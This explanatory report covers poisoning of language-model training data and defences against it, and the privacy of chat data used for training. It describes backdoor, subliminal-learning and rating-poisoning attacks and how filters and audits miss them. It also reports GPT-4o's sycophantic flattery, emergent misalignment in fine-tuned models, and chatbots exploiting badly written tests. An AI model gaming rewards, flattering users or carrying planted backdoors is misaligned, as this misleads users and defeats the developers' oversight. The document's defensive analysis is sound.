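An outlier detector converts each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar content are close together, then looks for records far from the rest. One method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the records vary most and removes the records farthest along it. This works only if the hostile records cause much of the variation.

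In a large corpus, hostile records will almost never add as much variance as the honest records have. If distance in some direction is measured in standard deviations of the honest records, their variance is 1. If a share ε of all records is hostile and lies δ units from the honest average, the hostile records add roughly εδ² to the variance. This added variance reaches 1 when δ = 1/√ε. If 5% of the records are hostile, that δ is about 4.5, which is conceivable. If 250 in a billion are hostile, it is 2,000, and no readable text would be that far from everything else.

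Suppose the team somehow knew the right direction, and the hostile records were 5 standard deviations out. If the honest records followed a bell curve, only about 290 in a billion would be that far out, so the team could delete everything beyond that point. But if the honest records varied twice as much, the same hostile records would be only 2.5 standard deviations out, and about 6.2 million in a billion honest records would be at least that far out. Real text probably has more extreme records than a bell curve does, which would make the problem worse.

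The team can reduce the variation by comparing each post only with similar ones, such as other posts about boilers on home heating forums. Unusual posts then stand out more. But the smaller the group, the easier it is for an attacker to supply most of it, in which case the honest posts become the outliers.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose 250 of the invented company's billion documents are poisoned, the number that was enough to create a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A very good filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of the good ones. It removes 247 or 248 poisoned documents and leaves two or three. It also removes about a million good documents, so only about one in 4,000 of the removed documents is poisoned.

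The company can do without a million documents, because they are only 0.1% of its corpus. Discarding them all makes much more sense than having people review them to rescue the good ones. At ten seconds each, the review would take about a year and a half of one person's working time, and ten seconds is too short to spot a carefully disguised record. Spending ten minutes checking each document's account and claims would take about 90 working years and recover at most 0.1% of the corpus.

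A filter's recall matters much more here than its false-positive rate. A filter with recall r lets through a share 1 − r of the hostile documents, so an attacker who needs N documents in the corpus has to submit N/(1 − r).

| Recall | Attacker's work multiplied by | Documents needed to get 250 through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 313 |

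The attacker would have to post 630,000 comments to get past the best of these filters but only about 7,900 to get past the worst, based on the estimate that 250 documents require 6,300 comments.

A team can measure a filter's recall only on attacks it already has examples of. A filter that catches 99% of known attacks may catch only 20% of a new kind, and an attacker who can choose will use the new kind. The formula also holds only if misses are random, but an attacker who can run a published filter can test drafts against it and post only the ones it misses.

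A more realistic test leaves one kind of attack out of the filter's training data at a time. For example, the team could build the filter using examples of gibberish backdoors and planted instructions, then measure its recall on false product claims. Recall will usually be lower than on the normal test, but it is a better guide to how the filter would perform against a new attacker. Since false alarms do fairly little harm, the team could also accept a false-positive rate of 1% if that raised recall on the attacks it had left out.

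### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Some hostile records may look harmless even to a careful reader. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give a teacher model a private instruction to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers, and a student model trains on the rest. When researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before training.

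Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any topic then tends to move the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. The effect almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for a skill. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student built on the same model improved at counting after training on those answers. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special training.

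Researchers disagree about the other conditions. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% with an empty one.

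In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained whole models. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. To separate it from chance, they looked at students that favoured the chosen animal more than any comparison student did. In one family of small models, the median rise in the animal's probability among these students was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed. The strongest transfers between different models in that family often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

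One of their experiments helps explain why reading single records fails. They replaced the teacher's number lists with random lists that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. In the same small models, these lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, although in another model family they passed on only 5% to 36%. Where the trait depends on frequencies across the whole data set, no single record contains it, but a method that counts numbers across many records might detect it.

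The effect also seems easy to disrupt. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the hidden signal. This suggests that a developer could largely protect itself by paraphrasing or excluding text from a closely related model.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that worked despite both precautions. They started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday requests that developers use for fine-tuning. They instructed a teacher model to answer the requests briefly and show love for a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, or in which a language model detected the slightest favourable sentiment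 in any of three readings. The remaining answers looked like a data set for teaching a model to be brief.

The researchers used two teachers, Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and trained four students, including both teacher models. To measure the attack, they asked each student for its favourite religion, president, leader or country, using 50 wordings. Students trained on Gemma's data named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with well under 1% for students trained on clean data. For GPT-4.1's data, the average was 37%, partly because its pro-Stalin answers had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 would not play the role of a Stalin supporter.

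They then applied six data-level defences to Gemma's data before training, including random deletion for comparison. In the basic setting, the defender is looking for poisoning but doesn't know the method or the target. In the oracle setting, the defender knows both. Each figure is an average over 16 training runs, one for each pair of student and target.

| Defence | What the defender does | Answers naming the target |
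|---|---|---|
| None | Trains on all the data | 51% |
| Random deletion | Deletes 10% of records at random | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | Deletes records with words that are unusually common compared with the original Alpaca answers | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | Does the same, but compares with a clean version of the short answers | 53% |
| Judge, basic | Has a language model list suspicious themes in up to 1,000 records, then check every record for them | 53% |
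| Judge, oracle | Gives the judge a full description of the attack and the target | 48% |
| Paraphrase | Has another model rewrite every answer | 36% |

Random deletion should do little or nothing, yet the attack's success rate was five points higher with it than with no defence. Differences of about five points are therefore probably due to chance, and none of the filters clearly helped. Only paraphrasing noticeably reduced the effect, and about 70% of it remained.

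The judge caught at most 1.2% of poisoned records in the basic setting and 5.8% in the oracle setting, and the word-frequency filter never caught more than 5.4%. Even when 5.8% are caught, an attacker has to do only 1.06 times as much work. On clean data, the basic judge flagged 7.8% of records and the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6%, so they hardly distinguished poisoned records from clean ones.

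Both filters did find every poisoned record in a set with a conspicuous trigger word. An oracle judge, given a list of which answer stood for what, also caught all 1,035 records in each of two attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers, without flagging any of the 1,035 clean records beside them. Nobody could give the judge such a list for Phantom Transfer, because even the researchers don't know which features of the text carry the preference. They suggest that models learn similar associations between topics and phrasings during pretraining, which would explain why the attack works between unrelated models and survives paraphrasing.

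Draganov and colleagues tested five more defences on one student, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four were outlier detectors, including spectral signatures, and with these the student still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. This was a hard test because every record was poisoned, so the detectors had no clean majority to compare with. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on real examples of all four poisons, which no actual defender would have. It stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but with the other three attacks the student still named the target in 34% to 56% of answers.

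The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned records, not their number, which also limits who could use it. For example, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Someone who posts comments across the web could not practically poison a large enough share, but a supplier that provides an entire fine-tuning set could. A developer that generates training answers with another company's model would be exposed in the same way.

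The results also varied a lot by target. The researchers tried 30 public figures, with 10,000 records for each. For 11 of them, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong, the largest student became at least ten percentage points more likely to name the person. For several others, such as Pablo Picasso and George Orwell, that likelihood didn't change.

### What audits of the trained models found

If the data looks clean, the team may still notice a problem in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues audited student models trained on the pro-Reagan data with Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model at length and another scores the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention and a clean model scored 6.4, so the audit did little to distinguish them.

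Simple, direct questions, such as asking the model what it is loyal to, worked better. A judge decided that something was wrong in every such audit of the poisoned models and in 30% of those of the clean model. But it often couldn't identify the problem. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1 and in none of those of GPT-4.1 Mini. The only clean model was a Gemma-3, so the results for the other students can't be compared with those for clean versions of the same models.

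The researchers also made a backdoored version from 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean records. Its students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Under direct questioning, the backdoored Gemma-3 raised suspicion in 80% of audits, while the other three students did so in only 20%, 10% and 0%, and the clean model in 10%. The judge did not recognise a backdoor or mention Catholicism or Reagan in any of these audits.

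### What strict filters remove by mistake

The records that these defences deleted suggest whose text a stricter filter would remove. The word-frequency filter was triggered by the formatting of computer code, so it deleted sorting functions, database queries and web page templates. The oracle judge, used to detect affection for the United Kingdom, deleted an answer naming the author of *Jane Eyre* and a party shopping list that used the British term for rubbish bags. Honest contributors could have written any of these records, and a judge that screens for a particular bias can easily remove a dialect from the training data.

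Other filters have similar weaknesses. A test for improbable text relies on a language model trained on little writing in small languages or regional dialects, so it may flag honest sentences in them. It can also flag chemical names and legal citations. A quality classifier trained on standard English may give low scores to text with unfamiliar spelling.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide all this. Suppose 500,000 of the company's billion documents are in one small language, and the filter wrongly removes 40% of them. Those 200,000 documents add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the company could still report 0.1% while its model became noticeably worse in that language. If the filter missed the hostile documents in that language, their share of the remaining text in it would rise by two-thirds, which would strengthen an attack like Phantom Transfer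 that depends on share.

The company can find such losses by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each language, dialect and subject. It could then apply a more lenient threshold where that rate is high. But an attacker who learned of this could write in whichever language had the most lenient threshold.

### Filtering out a whole topic

Filtering has worked much better for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a blocklist of terms and a small classifier to remove text that might help someone make biological weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They wanted protection that would last after release, because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune away the refusals it learned in post-training.

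O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of related text. They report that the models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing post-training safeguards, which have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

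University of Oxford (2025) quotes Casper's conclusion that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. This conclusion is too strong, since the experiment covered only a limited amount of further training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) showed in *DETER* that more protection is possible. They filtered medical text from the pretraining data of a billion-parameter model and also trained the model to predict such text badly. Restoring the missing knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

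Developers of biological models, which learn from protein or genetic sequences, have also begun to leave out dangerous data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming performance on other proteins. The models ranged from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and this selective effect was larger in the bigger ones. An earlier paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), cautioned that nobody had fully tested whether such filtering withstands hostile fine-tuning, or whether the models still contain the knowledge in a form that ordinary tests miss.

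### Why topics are easier to filter than intentions

Hostile records are harder to screen out than records on a particular topic. A hostile contributor's intention may leave no trace in the text, and if a filter does find one, the contributor can write differently next time. Recall measured on past attacks is therefore not a fair guide to recall on future ones. For a topic such as virology, recall on past papers is a fair guide, because the topic is visible in the words and virologists writing for each other have no reason to disguise it. People can label thousands of examples and mostly agree, and a classifier trained on these labels will recognise new virology papers.

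Mistakes also matter less when filtering out a topic than when filtering out backdoors. Learning a difficult subject probably takes a lot of text, so a filter that removes 95% of it can be largely effective. An attacker planting a backdoor can offset the same removal rate by submitting twenty times as many documents. A team that wants a model to know nothing about a subject can also delete borderline documents freely, but it can't delete every document that might have a hidden purpose, since any document might.

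A team can sometimes turn the harder problem into the easier one by filtering for what an attacker would want the model to do. To guard against Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, for example, the invented company could remove every document that recommends downloading and running a program, regardless of author or purpose, unless it comes from a software project the company has checked. This would also remove many honest installation guides, which its coding assistant might need. The company could make similar lists for other dangerous actions, such as sending passwords to a stranger or switching off a security check. Such lists would not help against someone who wants the chatbot to recommend a certain brand of boiler valve, because honest customers recommend boiler valves too.

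## Training on users' conversations and ratings

A developer that runs its own chatbot can train on text that web crawlers can't reach, including users' questions, the documents they paste in and their corrections of wrong answers. It can also train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each record is tied to an account, which makes it easier to trace than most web text. But people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on a forum, and an attacker can contribute data just by signing up.

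### How conversations and ratings enter training

The most direct use of users' conversations is fine-tuning. The developer picks conversations that went well and trains the model to produce the chatbot's side of them. If an answer was poor, someone can write a better one before training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers suggest better responses to some users' chats. A developer can train the model to write only the answers, not the users' messages. This only partly protects users, because an answer can repeat what the user wrote, as when a chatbot polishes somebody's letter and returns most of it unchanged.

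The model can't imitate a rating, so developers usually turn ratings into a reward, a number that stands for how good an answer is. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts which answers people prefer. A standard formula converts the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A thumbs-up on a single answer involves no comparison, so a developer can instead train the reward model to predict the chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up.

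The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, because some odd answers score well without being useful. People never see most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a small number of ratings can influence answers to questions whose answers nobody rated.

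### What four companies do by default

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled and compared 28 policies, help pages and notices from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thinner, because its written policies don't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface.

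Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the new system as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using the chatbot. King and colleagues classify the system as opt-out.

According to the companies' own pages from 2026, ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out (OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*), Google trains on chats when the "Keep activity" setting is on, and Meta's training sources include people's interactions with its AI features. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the most detailed storage periods of the four.

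Two of the entries for Meta below are older. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out, and Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let users opt out only in Brazil and Europe. The entry on what happens to deleted chats also comes from Axios.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How consumers can refuse | Opt out, for new conversations | Switch off a setting, for stored and new conversations | Switch off "Keep activity", for future chats | No clear route in most countries |
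| Accounts left out by default | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare, API | Work, Government, Education, API | Work and school accounts may have other terms | None listed |
| Storage if training is on | No fixed period given | Up to 5 years | 18 months, unless the user changes it | No fixed period given |
| Storage if training is off | No separate period given | 30 days | 72 hours | Not stated |
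| If the user deletes a chat | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers read stay for up to 3 years | No use in future training |

API accounts belong to programmers who connect their own software to a model. Leaving these and other business accounts out of training creates what King and colleagues call a two-tiered system, in which organisations get privacy by default and most consumers have to ask for it. It also affects the integrity of the training data, because the consumer accounts that contribute by default are usually the cheapest for an attacker to open in bulk.

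Rating a chatbot's response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats with a piece of feedback, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It treats feedback from business accounts similarly. Someone who presses thumbs-down because the chatbot got her medication wrong may therefore make a conversation she wanted to keep private available for training.

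Another exception covers conversations that Anthropic's software flags as possible breaches of its rules. The company may keep these for up to two years and use them to train the models that detect misuse. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* states that this applies even to people who have turned training off.

Meta trained its basic Llama 2 models without its users' data but used information from its products and services to build new models for its first consumer AI features, according to its *Privacy Matters* (2023). Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that by December 2025, Facebook's privacy policy covered the prompts people give its AI, the responses and their feedback. The policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, although nobody has asked that user's permission.

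### From the screen to the training set

Suppose a tenant asks the invented company's chatbot to help her write to her landlord about a faulty boiler. She pastes in his last email, which includes his phone number, and mentions that her daughter's asthma is getting worse. The chatbot writes a good letter, and she presses thumbs-up.

The company first has to check whether she agreed to training. If the setting was on by default, the record shows only that she didn't turn it off. The company could ask her directly, but fewer people would say yes, and those who did might not be typical. It could also ask when she rates the answer, though it would then get fewer ratings. In either case, it should store the setting that applied that day with the conversation, because her choice and the company's terms may later change. The landlord hasn't agreed to anything. If the daughter had written the message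 herself, her consent would have been doubtful too, since children can't legally give it. King and colleagues found that four of the six companies, including Google, appear to include children's chats in training, though Google required teenagers to opt in.

The company then has to decide how long to keep the conversation. Keeping it longer gives the company more time to notice that many accounts are pushing the same claim, but also leaves more data for a thief to steal. Deleting a conversation has limited effect once training on it begins. Anthropic says that the data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models, even after a user deletes the chat or turns off the setting that allows training.

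Before training, the company removes the tenant's account name. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes this step as automatic, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before it sends them to outside reviewers. But the letter still contains the landlord's number and mentions the child's illness. Of the companies King and colleagues studied in 2025, only Microsoft stated in its policy that it removed specific items such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Anthropic now says it filters or obscures sensitive data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information. Neither company reports how much of this data its software catches. King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know what companies remove or how they clean the data.

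Removing the account name also weakens the company's defences against poisoning. If nothing connects the tenant's conversations, staff can't limit how many come from her account or find them all when she asks for them to be deleted. As a compromise, the company could replace her account name with a random code and keep the table linking the two in a separate system that few people can open. It could use the code to apply its limits, then delete the code before training.

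The company doesn't need to train on every conversation. If it picks conversations at random, someone with a thousand conversations will supply about a thousand times as many as someone with one. It can give people equal weight by picking accounts first and then one conversation from each. Picking only conversations with a thumbs-up would yield better answers on average, but it would also let the users who give ratings choose the training data.

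A reviewer might notice that the letter identifies a sick child, or that an answer recommends a dangerous repair, but the reviewer then knows about the child too. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from chats they were shown. OpenAI and Google both warn people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. At the invented company, one person spending a minute on each conversation would take about a month to read 1% of the million, and would see 10,000 conversations.

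### What people tell chatbots

Much of the public evidence on what people type to chatbots comes from WildChat, a set of one million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues released in 2024. They offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website to people who agreed to share their chats. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues sorted WildChat conversations by task and found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code.

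Those tasks can expose personal details because people paste in whole emails, contracts and files, which often contain other people's details as well as their own. If 5% of the invented company's conversations were translation requests and the same rate applied, about 24,000 of those requests would contain identifying details. The researchers also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which a search for names and numbers wouldn't catch.

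These shares could be too low for an ordinary chatbot, because people who knew that researchers would publish their chats may have held back. They could also be too high, because an automatic search also flags the names of celebrities and fictional characters, which reveal nothing about the user. Whatever the exact share, King and colleagues point out that a form might record that someone has an illness, while a conversation can also reveal how she caught it and what she fears will happen next.

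### Attacks through ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who helps rate answers. The attacker writes some of the prompts, adds a secret trigger to them and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the chatbot to comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger.

With 0.5% of the ratings poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Corrupting the chatbot was harder, because the attacker had to control about 5% of the ratings for the backdoor to work reliably on new requests. One likely reason is that the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores across many prompts, so the trigger has to appear often enough during training for the false scores to matter. An ordinary user of a popular chatbot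 couldn't supply 5% of all ratings, but a dishonest worker in a small team of paid raters might.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with much less access, who can only talk to the chatbot and vote on its answers, as any user can. The attacker prompts the model to give either a planted answer or an ordinary one, then votes up the planted answer or votes down the ordinary one. When the developer later trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give the planted answer to people who never saw the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to add invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news.

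The attack can teach a model a new fact, even though a vote contains almost no information by itself, because the attacker's prompt supplies the fact and the model's answer repeats it in the training data. A developer that keeps only the votes and the answers would miss the prompt, which is the suspicious part of the conversation. It should inspect the prompt as well, or generate a fresh answer to a neutral version of the question and have somebody rate that instead. The second option would block this route but discard the answer the user actually saw.

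These are laboratory results, and commercial developers rarely explain how much weight they give to users' votes. If a company uses votes only to find problems for staff to investigate, the attack would fail. If it trains on them directly, one determined user might be able to get the model to make a narrow claim on a subject that few honest users rate.

### A security assistant that ignored one user

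Faulty labels can also do damage in a specialised model. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, considered a security team that uses a language model to sort alerts into malicious and harmless. An attacker prepares the fine-tuning data and offers the fine-tuned model as an improvement, aiming to have it dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

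The researchers created 1,000 artificial alerts, 150 of them malicious. They apparently added 100 malicious alerts about Alice labeled "benign", which made up about 9% of the combined set. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Malicious alerts about Alice that it dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
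| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models may have stopped detecting malicious alerts altogether, which would be a simpler explanation than the perfect backdoor Karlsen and Eilertsen describe. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and dismissed none of Alice's alerts, exactly as a model that called every alert malicious would if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious. On the same test, a model that called every alert harmless would score 82.7% and dismiss all of Alice's alerts, as both poisoned models did. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught.

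Because most alerts are harmless, a useless model can score above 80%, and a security team that looked only at accuracy might install it. A company could also create this problem itself by regularly fine-tuning its assistant on its analysts' decisions. An analyst could then teach the assistant to ignore alerts about a colleague by dismissing all of them.

### Harm without an attacker

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to reverse it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

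OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to user ratings. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The voters were probably honest, but people sometimes prefer agreement to a correct answer.

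Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests, which had good results, and a trial with a small share of users, which suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial couldn't easily have caught the sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward also encouraged. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the votes alone.

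This kind of failure is harder to filter out than an attack because the votes don't come from a few suspicious accounts and no single conversation looks wrong. Limiting each account to five votes would hardly help if most people lean slightly the same way. More votes would give a more precise estimate of what users like, but not a better measure of good advice.

Training on faulty answers can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate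 reason, such as a security class. The model had apparently learned something about deceiving users as well as about code.

Few real data sets consist entirely of bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Broad misbehaviour appeared once the share of incorrect answers reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. A few users who upvote wrong answers are therefore unlikely to cause it in a model fine-tuned on a large, varied data set. The risk is greater with a narrow data set. If a company fine-tuned a health assistant only on answers that users had upvoted, and users often upvoted comforting but wrong advice, a quarter of those answers could well be wrong.

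A low share of bad data can still do damage that these experiments didn't measure. A model that gives wrong advice about boilers is a problem even if it never talks about enslaving humans. The thresholds also come from fine-tuning on example answers, so they may not apply to training with a reward.

### What the defences cost

Suppose the invented company collects 50,000 ratings from its million conversations, and only 100 of those ratings are about boiler valves. An attacker who wants the chatbot to recommend one brand of valve adds 300 more. The attacker's ratings make up 0.6% of all ratings but 75% of those about valves, so a defence that checks only the overall share would miss them.

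| Defence | Effect on this campaign | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most five ratings per account | The attacker needs 60 accounts | Frequent users have less influence |
| A month's delay before use | Staff have time to notice and block the accounts | Slower improvement and longer storage |
| Separate review of rare topics | Staff see a sudden rise in votes about valves | Staff read more private conversations |
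| Trusted raters | The 300 votes don't count | Wages, and a narrower range of opinions |
| Rewards not drawn from users | The 300 votes don't count | The model learns less about what users want |

Limits per account work better against an attacker who needs a large share of all ratings. To supply 5% of them, the share in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the attacker would have to cast about 2,600 votes, which takes more than 500 accounts under the same limit. How difficult that is depends on how hard it is to open an account. Asking for a phone number or payment makes it harder to open many accounts, but it also gives the company more personal data to protect and turns away some honest people.

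A delay helps only if someone looks for warning signs in the meantime. An attacker who behaves normally for six months before voting will get past it. A delay also conflicts with short storage periods, because a company that deletes conversations after 72 hours can't hold them for a month before training on them. The company could keep only the coded account name, the topic and the vote for longer, but staff would then have less to examine if something looked odd.

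Reviewing rare topics takes little time in this example, since staff could read all 400 conversations about valves in under seven hours. But rare topics also include rare diseases and small religious communities, where a reviewer is more likely to recognise the person. The company would also have to decide how broadly to define a topic. If it used "home repairs" instead of "boiler valves", the 300 votes might go unnoticed among several thousand honest ones.

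Trusted raters are easier to identify than anonymous users, but they can also be wrong or dishonest, and the attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study was a trusted rater. So the company would need several people to rate each answer independently and compare their choices. A rater in an office also can't tell whether the advice fixed the tenant's boiler. Using artificial prompts would protect users' privacy but miss many of the odd requests that real people make.

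A company can avoid human ratings for some tasks by running tests on code or having another model judge answers against written rules. Anthropic describes giving Claude a set of principles, some about privacy, to guide its training and its judgments about outputs. Users who vote in bad faith can't affect a reward calculated without human ratings. But the judging model may have its own biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit a badly written test just as it can learn to please users.

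The invented company can keep its users' votes out of the reward and still learn from them. It can treat a cluster of thumbs-down votes as a complaint, have staff find out what went wrong, and have them write new training examples that contain no user's details. A false complaint would then waste an employee's time without changing the model. The company would learn more slowly than a competitor that trained on every vote, and it would have to pay people to investigate, so it might do this only for health, money, security and product recommendations. For style, such as whether people like bullet points, it could use the votes directly and accept that some are dishonest.

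## Limiting the influence of any one contributor

Some hostile records and private details will get past every filter, so a team may want the training method to limit the damage. If no contributor can change the model much, one person's hostile records do little harm and another's private details are hard to recover. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the bad record, and it can be proved mathematically. But a model that learns little from any one person also learns little from people who know something unusual. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable when contributors differ greatly.

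### Training as averaging

For each record in a batch, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the parameters to make that record more probable. The program averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction and starts on the next batch.

A single attacker can greatly change an ordinary average. If 999 contributors send the number 0 and one sends 1,000,000, the average is 1,000. The program can prevent this by clipping, or shortening every gradient that exceeds a set length. But an attacker can still send a gradient of the permitted length that points in a harmful direction.

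El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument on the claim that secure training is at least as hard as secure averaging. Suppose each contributor holds one list of numbers, and the task is to find the list with the smallest total squared distance from all the contributors' lists. The answer is the average of those lists. A training method that is secure for every task must therefore compute averages securely, so any limit on secure averaging also applies to that method.

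This leaves open whether language is an easier case. Someone who contributes text also can't send an arbitrary gradient, because the training program calculates the gradient from the text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as arbitrary gradients, but the proof covers simpler models, such as linear regression, and relies on assumptions that language models don't meet.

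### The limit on resisting poison

Suppose that f of N contributors are hostile, and that every honest contributor's list lies within a distance D of zero. The team wants the average of the honest lists but doesn't know who is honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a squared error of

f²D² / (2(N − f)²)

or less. The proof describes two situations that look identical to the team. Take five contributors, one of them hostile, and suppose that four send −1 and one sends +1.

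- In one world, the contributor who sent +1 is hostile. The honest average is −1.
- In the other world, one of those who sent −1 is hostile. The honest contributors sent −1, −1, −1 and +1, so their average is −0.5.

The team receives the same five numbers in both worlds, so its method must give the same answer in both. The best answer is −0.75, halfway between the two averages, which is wrong by 0.25 in either world. Any other answer would be wrong by more than 0.25 in one of them.

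In general, N − f contributors send −D and f send +D. The honest average is −D in one world and −D + 2fD/(N − f) in the other. These differ by 2fD/(N − f), so any answer is at least fD/(N − f) from one of them. Squaring this gives f²D²/(N − f)², which is twice the figure in the theorem.

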